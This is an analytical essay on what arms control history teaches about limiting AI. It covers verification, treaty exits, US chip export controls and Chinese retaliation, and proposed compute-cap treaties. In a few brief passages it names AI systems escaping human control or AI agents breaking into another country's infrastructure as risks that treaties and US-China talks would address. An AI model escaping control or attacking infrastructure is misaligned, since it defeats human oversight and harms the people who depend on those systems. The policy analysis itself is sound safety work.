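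Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at his palaces and at the offices of the agency that guarded him. Inspectors had good reason to investigate that agency because it had also hidden the weapons work. But the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow Saddam, so he had grounds to keep inspectors out. American officials took his obstruction as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the two countries would have avoided the 2003 war without this conflict between transparency and security. That seems too strong, because removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998.

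Under the naval treaties between the world wars, governments could watch one another build battleships, but limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain refused to admit inspectors because they would have found how few weapons it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which was relying on a British promise of help against Germany.

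Negotiators can sometimes reduce the conflict between verification and military secrecy. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that inspectors checking a ban on intermediate-range missiles could go anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept such visits itself. A later proposal gave inspectors access to only one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles. This helped make the 1987 treaty possible.

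The model is better at explaining why states sign so few agreements than why signed ones collapse. It also assumes that a state caught cheating will face consequences. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The missile treaty gives this some support. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, but it did not leave the treaty until 2019.

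For nuclear weapons, the conflict between transparency and security favours chokepoint control. Inspecting most of the plants that produce fissile material would reveal few other military secrets, whereas searching for bomb-making could take inspectors into many military bases. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran followed this logic. It required close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no routine monitoring of military bases.

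A broader limit can be easier to check but too costly to accept. Coe and Vaynman point out that the powers of the 1920s and 1930s could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have removed the need to distinguish lorries from military transports. Such a ban would have been a kind of chokepoint control, but hardly any government would have accepted the economic cost.

### Technologies with many civilian uses

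Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, argue that two properties of a technology can make inspections more necessary or more dangerous. (Daley discusses their work in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine.) The first, *distinguishability*, is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. If the two look alike, inspectors have to see more. The second, *integration*, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If they use it everywhere, each visit reveals more about things the agreement doesn't cover.

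Vaynman and Volpe applied these ideas in 2023 to 24 technologies, some of which changed enough over time to count more than once. Their 29 cases fall into four groups:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Fewest obstacles to a deal | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Deals rely on spying or on restricted inspections |
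| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Intrusive inspections can work | 5 cases, including cyberweapons, modern drones and satellites since 1970. Deals almost always fail |

Satellites moved from the easiest group to the hardest. In the 1960s American analysts were confident that they could tell a Soviet scientific satellite from an orbiting weapon, and the 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in space had no inspection rules. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted the American space shuttle to count as an anti-satellite weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a complete ban would be impossible to verify, and that inspections could reveal too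 much about other American space systems.

The military and civilian uses of nuclear plants also look alike, but the plants are isolated from most other industry. In 1967 West Germany worried that Soviet inspectors would steal its nuclear know-how, but it did not object that inspections would reveal the rest of its defences. It later accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Poor relations between the superpowers may help explain why the first two rounds of satellite talks failed. But the third round also failed, even though relations were improving and the two governments signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987. Biological weapons belong to the hardest group, yet states still agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention, though without inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe also left out technologies that are only components of weapons, such as microprocessors, so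 their evidence does not directly cover AI chips. They still expect attempts to limit military AI to fail for the same reasons. They think rules about behaviour are more promising, although nobody would discover a violation until it had done harm.

On this evidence, AI chips make a worse chokepoint than uranium, because one data centre may serve both an army and many ordinary businesses. Agreements that limit which AI weapons a state may own face a similar problem, because inspectors would have to examine software inside military equipment. Bans on using a weapon largely avoid this problem, because victims can often see what happened.

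### When better monitoring reveals more

Better sensors can verify more without putting anyone inside a building, but Daley argues in the August 2026 War on the Rocks article that better analysis can also uncover more secrets. Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every AI training run above a certain size. Even brief reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory ran experiments or how reliable a country's computers were. A rival could use AI to combine those reports with satellite images, job advertisements and purchases to work out when the next model would be ready. It could also reanalyze the stored reports years later with better AI.

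Better monitoring could therefore make one side more confident and the other more reluctant. Collecting less information would leave some uncertainty about cheating, which opponents at home could use to demand more access.

Daley compares this with the talks on a nuclear test ban in 1963, when neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not technical calculations. The treaty the two countries signed that year allowed underground tests to continue.

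Daley proposes designing monitoring to reveal little beyond whether a state is complying, and to let the state check what the monitors have collected. The sensor at the missile factory did roughly this. Daley thinks nobody yet knows whether it can work for AI data centres against a determined state. The concern about stored data seems justified, because a government can't make a rival forget what it has learned. It applies mainly to chokepoint controls, which need continuous reports on an entire industry, while destroying a stockpile of mines leaves far less to study.

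### Moving to weapons the treaty leaves out

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of them, and Japan 315,000. With a few exceptions, nobody could start a new one for ten years. The treaty also limited cruisers, which were smaller warships, to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but it did not limit how many a navy could build. The leading navies soon began building cruisers up to the size and gun limits.

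In 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan agreed in London to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines too. The treaty exempted most warships under 600 tons, so Japan designed heavily armed torpedo boats to fit the exemption. One of them, the Tomozuru, was so top-heavy that it capsized in a storm in 1934.

Substitution weakened the Washington treaty, but a dispute over its limits ended it. Japan wanted the same limits as Britain and the United States. When they refused, Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and the treaty ended two years later. In 1937 Japan began building the Yamato, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. Even so, Coe and Vaynman credit the naval treaties with reducing spending on large warships for more than a decade.

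New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had similar gaps. It did not cover short-range nuclear weapons or some of the new systems that President Putin had announced. The two governments extended it for five years in 2021, but some experts had wanted a shorter extension tied to talks on the weapons it left out, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*.

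Substitution usually weakens weapon-specific agreements more than chokepoint controls, because engineers can often design a weapon that falls just outside an agreement's definition. The general-purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention closes this gap for poisons, but no one has found an equivalent for ships or missiles. A limit on plutonium, by contrast, applies to every kind of warhead. With AI, however, developers can substitute better algorithms for chips, so chokepoint controls are vulnerable to substitution too.

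### A new threat

No country left the 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines for more than 26 years after it came into force. Then five countries that border Russia, which never joined the convention, left within two months. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026.

Their stated reason was Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states said that the military threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their soldiers needed every option for defending the border. The ministers promised to keep following the laws of war. Officials in Finland, Lithuania and Poland then began planning to produce mines.

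A country at war cannot leave the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, until the war is over. In July 2025 Ukraine announced instead that it was suspending the convention, although the text has no provision for suspension. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay. The treaty still has about 160 members, but it no longer constrains armies in the part of Europe where they are most likely to want mines.

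A new threat strains weapon-specific agreements more than controls on chokepoints, because a country that leaves may be able to make the weapon on its own. Finland, for example, could make mines again without outside help once it left the mine ban treaty. A country that relies on imported enriched uranium or AI chips does not gain a supply by leaving an agreement, and its suppliers may cut it off. Chokepoint controls lose this advantage when a country already has the means of production. North Korea had its own plutonium when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, citing American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

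### A change of government

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to keep no more than 300 kg of uranium, enriched to no more than 3.67%, and to accept close inspection. In return, the United States, the European Union and the United Nations lifted many sanctions. American officials estimated that Iran would have needed about a year to produce enough material for a bomb.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. He objected that some limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. A new president could leave easily because Barack Obama had never submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty and most Republicans in Congress had opposed it. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* quotes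 an American judge who had warned decades earlier that a president might leave crucial treaties "with the stroke of a pen".

Iran stayed within the main limits for about a year, then began to exceed them. It started enriching uranium to 60% in April 2021, and in early 2023 a senior Pentagon official said it could make enough material for a bomb in about 12 days. Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of United Nations sanctions in 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

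This case suggests that good verification is not enough. The inspections worked, but the deal failed because one of its main parties no longer wanted it. Political change can also make agreements possible. Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, as New Books Network summarises it, argues that arms control can become possible when changes of leadership or social unrest create uncertainty. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise in the Soviet Union and Hassan Rouhani's election in Iran both preceded major deals.

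Chokepoint controls that depend on one or two governments are especially vulnerable when domestic politics leads one of them to reverse its policy. The Iran deal controlled a classic chokepoint, enriched uranium, and could not survive the withdrawal of the United States. A ban with 160 members could continue if any one of them left. Controls on an input also affect more companies than a ban on the weapon itself, each with a reason to lobby the next government for relief. But a country that abandons a ban on a cheap weapon may be able to make that weapon within months.

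### Whether one exit leads to another

American and Russian nuclear agreements have ended one after another since 2001, which makes it look as though each exit caused the next. Their history is more mixed than that:

| Agreement | How it ended | Stated reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002 | It wanted defences against terrorists and rogue states | Russia abandoned START II, a treaty on multiple-warhead missiles, the next day |
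| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | The United States left in August 2019 | Russian violations, and Chinese missiles that the treaty did not cover | The United States tested a previously banned type of missile 16 days later |
| Open Skies, 1992 | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 | Washington blamed Russian violations; Moscow blamed the American exit | The other members kept the treaty going |
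| New START, 2010 | Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired in 2026 | Russia cited American hostility and support for Ukraine | The United States stopped sharing its own data in 2023 |

The Open Skies Treaty is the clearest example of one country's exit causing another's. After the United States withdrew, Russia left too, saying that the remaining members might share information from their flights with Washington.

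The effects of the ABM exit are harder to judge. START II had never come into force, and in May 2002 Putin and George W. Bush had signed another agreement to reduce their deployed warheads. New START followed in 2010. But in 2018 Putin presented new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to the American exit, and some of them fell outside New START. So the damage may have taken 16 years to become obvious.

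The end of the INF Treaty did not directly end New START either, since the two governments extended New START 18 months later. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the general decline in relations better explain what happened after that. The timing is weak evidence that one collapse caused another, because the same hostility could have ended every agreement.

Studies of many treaties offer a better test, though they mostly cover subjects other than weapons. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* counted 572 occasions between 1945 and 2010 when one state left a treaty while other members stayed. In 350 of them, another state had already left the treaty. Earlier research that Schmidt cites also found that one exit makes others more likely. In the seven years after an exit, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with the country that left. Exits from security and economic treaties also reduced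 cooperation on other subjects.

The 7.9% effect is modest and concerns new agreements rather than the survival of old ones. But it weakens an important argument for weapon-specific agreements, that losing one leaves the rest unharmed. The effect may be stronger when a leading state withdraws. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* suggests that an organisation can survive a single departure but may end sooner if its most powerful member leaves or several members leave at about the same time.

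The number of parties also affects whether a treaty survives a withdrawal. A treaty between two states ends when either one leaves, whereas a larger treaty normally continues for the remaining members (Helfer, *Terminating Treaties*, 2012). The ABM Treaty therefore ended when the United States left, while the mine convention continued despite five withdrawals.

### Exit clauses and planned endings

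Most treaties include rules for leaving. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) found an exit clause in 60% of a random sample of 142 agreements, according to Helfer. More than half of the security agreements in the sample had none. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) found a withdrawal clause in 70% of the agreements in another sample. Only about 6% had no withdrawal clause, no provision for temporary exceptions and no end date.

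States do not often use exit clauses. Helfer reports 1,546 exits across 5,416 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. Only 191 of the treaties (3.5%) lost any members this way, and those lost an average of eight. The exit rate stayed roughly constant or fell slightly over fifty years.

We cannot tell from these figures whether exit clauses make treaties last longer. A clause might make a cautious government more willing to join, or it might make leaving easier later. Negotiators may also be more likely to include one when they expect trouble, which would make the clause look harmful even if it helped. The figures also include treaties on trade, fishing and human rights, so 3.5% is not the chance that a weapons treaty will fail.

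Arms control treaties often let a state leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The state has to explain those events, but it usually decides for itself whether they qualify. Its obligations continue during the notice period, which was six months under the ABM Treaty. That gives other governments time to persuade it to stay or prepare for its departure.

An agreement to limit AI would need a way to relax its limits as well as a way to leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers an agreement between China and the members of NATO to cap the compute used to train a model. Finke recommends that the cap last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising it. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the signatories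 could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end.

Finke finds problems with several simpler tests for raising the cap. Governments could wait for a period without serious AI accidents, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident deliberately. An expert council could decide when AI was safe enough, but governments might disagree with its judgement and would lose some control over their own policies. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but companies could spend the last months preparing to race as soon as it arrived.

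The proposal would let any member leave after an extraordinary event with four months' notice. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to catch up with the members and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so members would have roughly that long to respond. Four months is short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied, probably the ones in their sample that had exit clauses.

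Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider could catch up, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful. That treaty allowed no lawful exit before the end of 1936, but Japan left at the first opportunity. A ban on leaving can delay an exit without removing a state's reasons for wanting one.

Better algorithms could also make the cap ineffective before the five years ended. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold every year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a training run at the cap could achieve after five years what would have taken about 7,800 times as much compute at the start. Finke accepts that AI would keep improving under a fixed cap. The organisation might therefore have to lower the cap to maintain the same protection, even though its main task would be deciding when to raise it.

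Planning how they will end is a bigger problem for chokepoint controls than for most weapons bans. A ban on nerve gas never needs to be lifted, but a cap on compute holds back medicine and business as well as weapons, so governments will want to know when they can lift it.

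## Chokepoints controlled by suppliers or by agreement

The United States and its allies limit China's access to advanced chips without China's consent. They could instead give China a share in running the controls, under an agreement that also limited their own AI. Supplier control fails when the suppliers relent or the buyer finds another source. An agreement can fail because a party withdraws or cheats, though a party that benefits from the limits has some reason to keep them.

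### How China retaliated

A country that loses access to chips may control materials that the exporters need. China accounts for 99% of the world's primary gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Gallium and antimony are used in chips, satellites and military equipment, among other products.

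Since late 2024 the two governments have answered each other's restrictions several times. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) describes most of the Chinese steps:

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Restricts more chip technology, including high-bandwidth memory | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
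| April 2025 | Announces tariffs on most of the world | Controls exports of seven rare earth elements |
| September–October 2025 | Extends export bans to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Widens its rare earth controls |
| October–November 2025 | Suspends the rule on subsidiaries | Suspends the wider rare earth controls and the minerals ban |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote access to advanced chips | Threatens countermeasures, but suspends the minerals ban for two more months |

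The American chip controls explain only part of China's restrictions on minerals. The minerals ban of December 2024 came a day after new American chip restrictions, and most observers saw it as retaliation for them. But the rare earth controls of April 2025 followed tariffs. China had also held back rare earths from Japan in 2010, during a dispute over a fishing boat, so it might well have restricted minerals in a tariff war even if the United States had never restricted chips.

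China's retaliatory controls helped push Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war, The Straits Times reported. In the truce that October, the United States suspended its export control rule on subsidiaries, which had closed a major loophole, and China paused its latest rare earth restrictions in return, according to TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025).

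Two months later President Trump decided to let China buy Nvidia's H200 chips. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) attributes the decision to fear of disrupted trade. Rush Doshi, a former White House adviser on China, warned that the sales would be "possibly decisive in the AI race" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). If fear of retaliation was the reason, China weakened a chokepoint control without having to smuggle chips or build factories to make them.

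American companies also had reasons to want looser controls, since they lose money by enforcing the chokepoint. During the Cold War the federal government was the largest funder of their research. In 2024 businesses paid for 75% of American research and development and the government for only 19%, according to an article in the online magazine Lawfare. Government purchases make up less than 1% of sales at companies such as Micron and Qualcomm, while Chinese orders accounted for more than 20% of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022.

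China may also punish companies that obey American controls. In late 2026 three American government agencies warned that China could seize such companies' assets under new regulations and might stop some of their staff from leaving the country. China's commerce ministry replied that the rules target no particular country and accused Washington of a double standard, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). If China enforced the rules strictly, a company might have to break one government's law to comply with the other's.

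Retaliation also hurts China. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, wants Beijing to avoid restoring its rare earth controls because the trade truce would collapse. This may explain why China threatened countermeasures after the November rule on remote access but then extended its suspension of the minerals ban. The suspension runs only until 27 January 2027, so China can still threaten to restore the ban.

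On 16 October 2026, China also proposed controls on the export of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps, and it exempts technology that is already public. The proposal is weaker evidence of retaliation than the minerals ban, because China had restricted exports of some algorithms in 2020, before the main American chip controls, and the commerce ministry said the draft was partly meant to prevent misuse.

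### What China planned anyway

China has been trying to make its own chips whether or not anyone sells them to it, and it started well before the American rules of October 2022. It set up a national investment fund for its chip industry in 2014. A year later its industrial plan, Made in China 2025, aimed for the country to produce 70% of its core components and basic materials by 2025. Critics of the controls still often say that they taught China to make its own chips. President Trump said of chips in November 2026, "If we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves," according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

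The controls did change who buys Chinese chips. Chinese AI companies had preferred Nvidia's chips because they were better, which left Huawei short of customers. Once the United States showed that it could cut off the supply, relying on Nvidia became a risk. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tries to build its own. If the Chinese government had never feared a cutoff, it would probably have let its companies buy more of them.

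The controls also denied China the best chipmaking machines and memory, which strengthened its motive for self-sufficiency but left it with fewer means of achieving it. So far the lack of means has mattered more, since Huawei still produces only a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. That could change if Chinese toolmakers succeed. Judging the controls' effect properly would require knowing how China would have progressed had it kept access to foreign machines, which nobody can observe. Steinfeld (2025), a law review article, takes as given the American goal of slowing China's technological progress and argues that the controls in many ways fail to meet it or risk failing.

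AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a control that would give China less reason to build a separate industry. Officials would keep the American advantage at a fixed size, rather than maximize it, by limiting the quality of exported chips and raising the limit as Huawei's chips improved. They would also have to watch quantity, since enough older chips can make up for a lack of new ones. The proposal depends on China wanting to buy. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, but few have shipped, which may mean that Beijing prefers to protect Huawei's market.

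### The resentment of nuclear importers

Nuclear exporters met a milder form of this resistance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group sets its export rules without the buyers' participation. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has complained for decades of undue restrictions on these exports and asked for rules that all states negotiate. The suppliers' 2008 exception for India made the complaint harder to answer, because India had never joined the treaty.

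Some countries responded by enriching uranium themselves. Argentina secretly built an enrichment plant after the United States stopped supplying it with enriched uranium. It revealed the plant in 1983 and never built a bomb. Brazil also developed enrichment in secret and has since refused to accept the Additional Protocol.

Resentment has made nuclear rules harder to tighten, but it has not destroyed them. Only North Korea has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This may be partly because members without nuclear weapons get benefits in return, including nuclear trade and some assurance that their neighbours are not building bombs. The American chip controls give China no comparable benefit, so the treaty's long life is better evidence for a bargain over chips than for controls that suppliers impose alone.

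### Three proposals for a shared chokepoint

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes such a bargain, which he calls the Secure Chips Agreement, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. In November 2025 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published a much stricter draft treaty. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, which appeared in July 2026, falls between the two. They differ in whom they would bind and how they would respond to a breach:

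| | Secure Chips Agreement | Scher and colleagues' draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Chip-supplying states, then importers that accept the rules. China probably stays out at first | The United States and China, then as many states as possible | The United States and China, then other states with little say |
| What inspectors check | Who holds advanced chips, and whether each country regulates its leading AI developers | Where AI chips are, what they compute, and what AI researchers are working on | Chip factories, and the work done in registered data centres |
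| Response to a breach | No more advanced chips until the country complies | Sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of the project | The parties destroy new compute if the deal ends |

#### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes turning today's export rules into an agreement that importers could join. A new International AI Agency would set safety standards for the most advanced AI. Members would sell large numbers of the best chips only to countries that met those standards, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty makes nuclear exports conditional on safeguards. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a country that broke the rules could not rely on its stockpile for long.

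The agreement would need few founding members, because the companies that dominate the chip supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies, whereas Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls.

First, six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) could report each transfer of chips to a registry. Auditors would then trace randomly chosen chips and hold the last recorded owner responsible for any they couldn't find. Later, exporters could sell chips with deliberately slow connections to other chips, so that a hospital could use them but nobody could easily link thousands of them to train a leading model.

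Belfield expects that excluded countries would smuggle chips, look for algorithms that need fewer of them, and build their own factories. He also expects some importers, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, to find the arrangement arrogant. China might see it as a new form of hostility, but he replies that the agreement would give China a way to regain access to the best chips, which the existing controls did not.

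That reply was stronger in September 2024, when Belfield was writing. He expected the export controls to last for the foreseeable future because both American parties supported them. Fifteen months later, Trump agreed to sell H200s to China without asking it to regulate its AI developers. If China can get better chips by offering trade concessions, it has less reason to accept safety rules in exchange for them.

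#### Scher and colleagues' draft treaty

Scher and colleagues, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their draft agreement would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about four times the upper limit. People could continue to use existing models.

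Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed and manages 40% of that in practice, 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in roughly 18 days and the upper one in roughly five years. Someone with 16 hidden chips could therefore do some unapproved training, but would need years to break the main limit.

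Better methods would weaken both this cap and the one Finke proposes. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines the inspections. Inspectors would look for such research through interviews and whistleblowers, because sensors cannot detect new ideas. The research ban is much harder to verify than a count of chips, and the treaty depends on both, so it does not really rest on one physical chokepoint.

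The draft agreement needs wide membership. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after the United States halted alone, and that somebody else would catch up perhaps a couple of years after the United States and China halted together. They propose sanctions against states that stay outside the agreement and, as a last resort, disrupting those states' projects.

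#### Plan A

Under Plan A, the two governments would keep developing AI, but together. According to Astral Codex Ten, they would allow chip factories to sell only to licensed customers and would move almost all existing chips into data centres that each side could audit. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. Both countries would then raise the permitted level of capability at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would pause once AI systems were about as capable as the best human experts, and spend roughly ten years using those systems to make more powerful AI safe.

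The plan has a deadline because its designers expect the deal to be fragile. They cite the end of New START and how briefly the nuclear deal with Iran lasted, and they want to achieve the agreement's purpose within a decade or two. Scher and colleagues' halt, by contrast, might have to last much longer than either of those agreements did.

Even Plan A does not rely on chips alone to prevent new weapons. The governments would also confine AI-driven industrial growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor, because the AI used to cure cancer could also help someone create a biological weapon. Inspectors there would examine laboratories and factories rather than data centres, much as inspectors under a weapon-specific agreement do.

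### Settling disputes

Critics object that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes short of destroying compute. Most disputes would probably be too small to justify that. For example, auditors might find a few thousand chips missing, or a company might train a model slightly above the limit. If the only penalty is to end the deal, the injured government may do nothing, and its rival may learn that small violations are safe.

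The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences shows that an agreement can survive a long dispute. In 1983 the United States found that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. The two countries had a standing commission where officials could raise such complaints in private. The Soviet government denied the violation until 1989, then agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty lasted another 13 years. If it had required each side to withdraw after a serious violation, it could have ended in the 1980s.

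Supporters still have a good reason for destroying new compute if the deal collapses. Suppose each country begins with 10 million advanced chips and has 100 million when one of them withdraws. If both keep everything, they resume the race with ten times as much computing power as they had at the start, and the years of cooperation will have made the race more dangerous. Destroying each country's 90 million new chips would return both roughly to where they started, so neither would gain much by leaving.

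But each government must believe that the chips would actually be destroyed. By the time of a violation, banks, hospitals and armies might all depend on them, and a government could easily decide that losing them would do more harm than the violation. A graduated response would make the threat more believable. The governments could first suspend deliveries of new chips, then shut down the data centre involved, and destroy chips only if the agreement ended. Belfield's penalty, a stop to imports, is easier to impose and to reverse, but it would have little effect on a country that can make its own chips.

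### Surveillance

The privacy objection depends on what inspectors can see as well as how many chips they monitor. In earlier work, Belfield and colleagues estimated that fewer than one in 400,000 chips are the most advanced AI chips, so monitoring those would not affect phones and personal computers. But hundreds of millions of people use models that run on those few chips, so inspectors might still gain access to private conversations.

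Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would create some risk of authoritarian control, but they think this risk is smaller than the one on the current path. Monitors would begin by working out whether chips are training a new model or running an old one, which they could do without reading users' questions. Better monitoring devices in the chips could later reduce the number of visits, but at the start inspectors would have constant physical access to the chips, and the low limit of 16 would bring many universities and ordinary companies into the system.

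The critical review of Plan A raises the concern that governments would later drop privacy rules. Building the rules into the monitoring equipment would make this harder but not impossible, because the governments that approve the first version of the equipment could also approve a later version without them.

### Whether China would sign

Many American critics expect China either to refuse such a deal or to sign it and cheat. Plan A is meant to work without trust. It lets each country audit the other and assumes that both will cheat as much as they can. It also argues that China would have reasons to join. China's leaders worry about losing control of AI too, and since China is behind, it would benefit from an agreement that enforced a tie.

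Some Chinese officials and advisers view arms control less favorably than Americans do. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts a conversation with a counterpart in Beijing, who was told that the Americans and Soviets had taken more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build up nuclear cooperation. The counterpart answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One remark cannot show what the Chinese leadership thinks, but it suggests that citing the Cold War as a success may not persuade anyone in Beijing.

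*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) appeared on 6 October, soon after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development. It argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten "throttling", or tighter limits on trade, to win an agreement that slows both countries. The United States would then be using supplier control to get a treaty rather than as a substitute for one.

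This proposal deals with a difficulty in Plan A. The leading country gives up more in a tie, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the costs of their own draft. A threat of tighter limits might persuade China to negotiate, but the United States would also have to be willing to give up its lead. If Beijing believed that the limits would tighten whatever it signed, it would see nothing to gain by agreeing.

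The record since 2024 gives the idea mixed support. China's objections to the November rule on remote access suggest that Chinese companies still need American chips, so the United States has something to bargain with. But it has mostly used that leverage to get minerals and trade concessions, and China has shown that it can make threats of its own. A threat over chips would work better if the United States and its allies first found other sources of gallium and rare earths, but that would take years.

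### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to limit chips, training or model weights. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reported that Bessent said afterwards he hoped to develop protocols on dangers such as AI agents that escape control and non-state hackers. Both governments face these dangers, so neither has to weaken itself relative to the other to deal with them.

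During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington a few days later, the two sides agreed to hold the dialogue regularly, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Such a channel could help if, for example, an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure and Washington needed to explain that it had not ordered an attack. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said the channel's value would depend on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end.

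Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the next round to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing methods would not oblige either country to hold back a model that failed the tests.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American chip rule. Xi called for cooperation against the safety risks of AI and said AI should always stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails", although in September he had been reluctant to add any. KJZZ reported that he did not say what these would be or when the governments would negotiate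 them.

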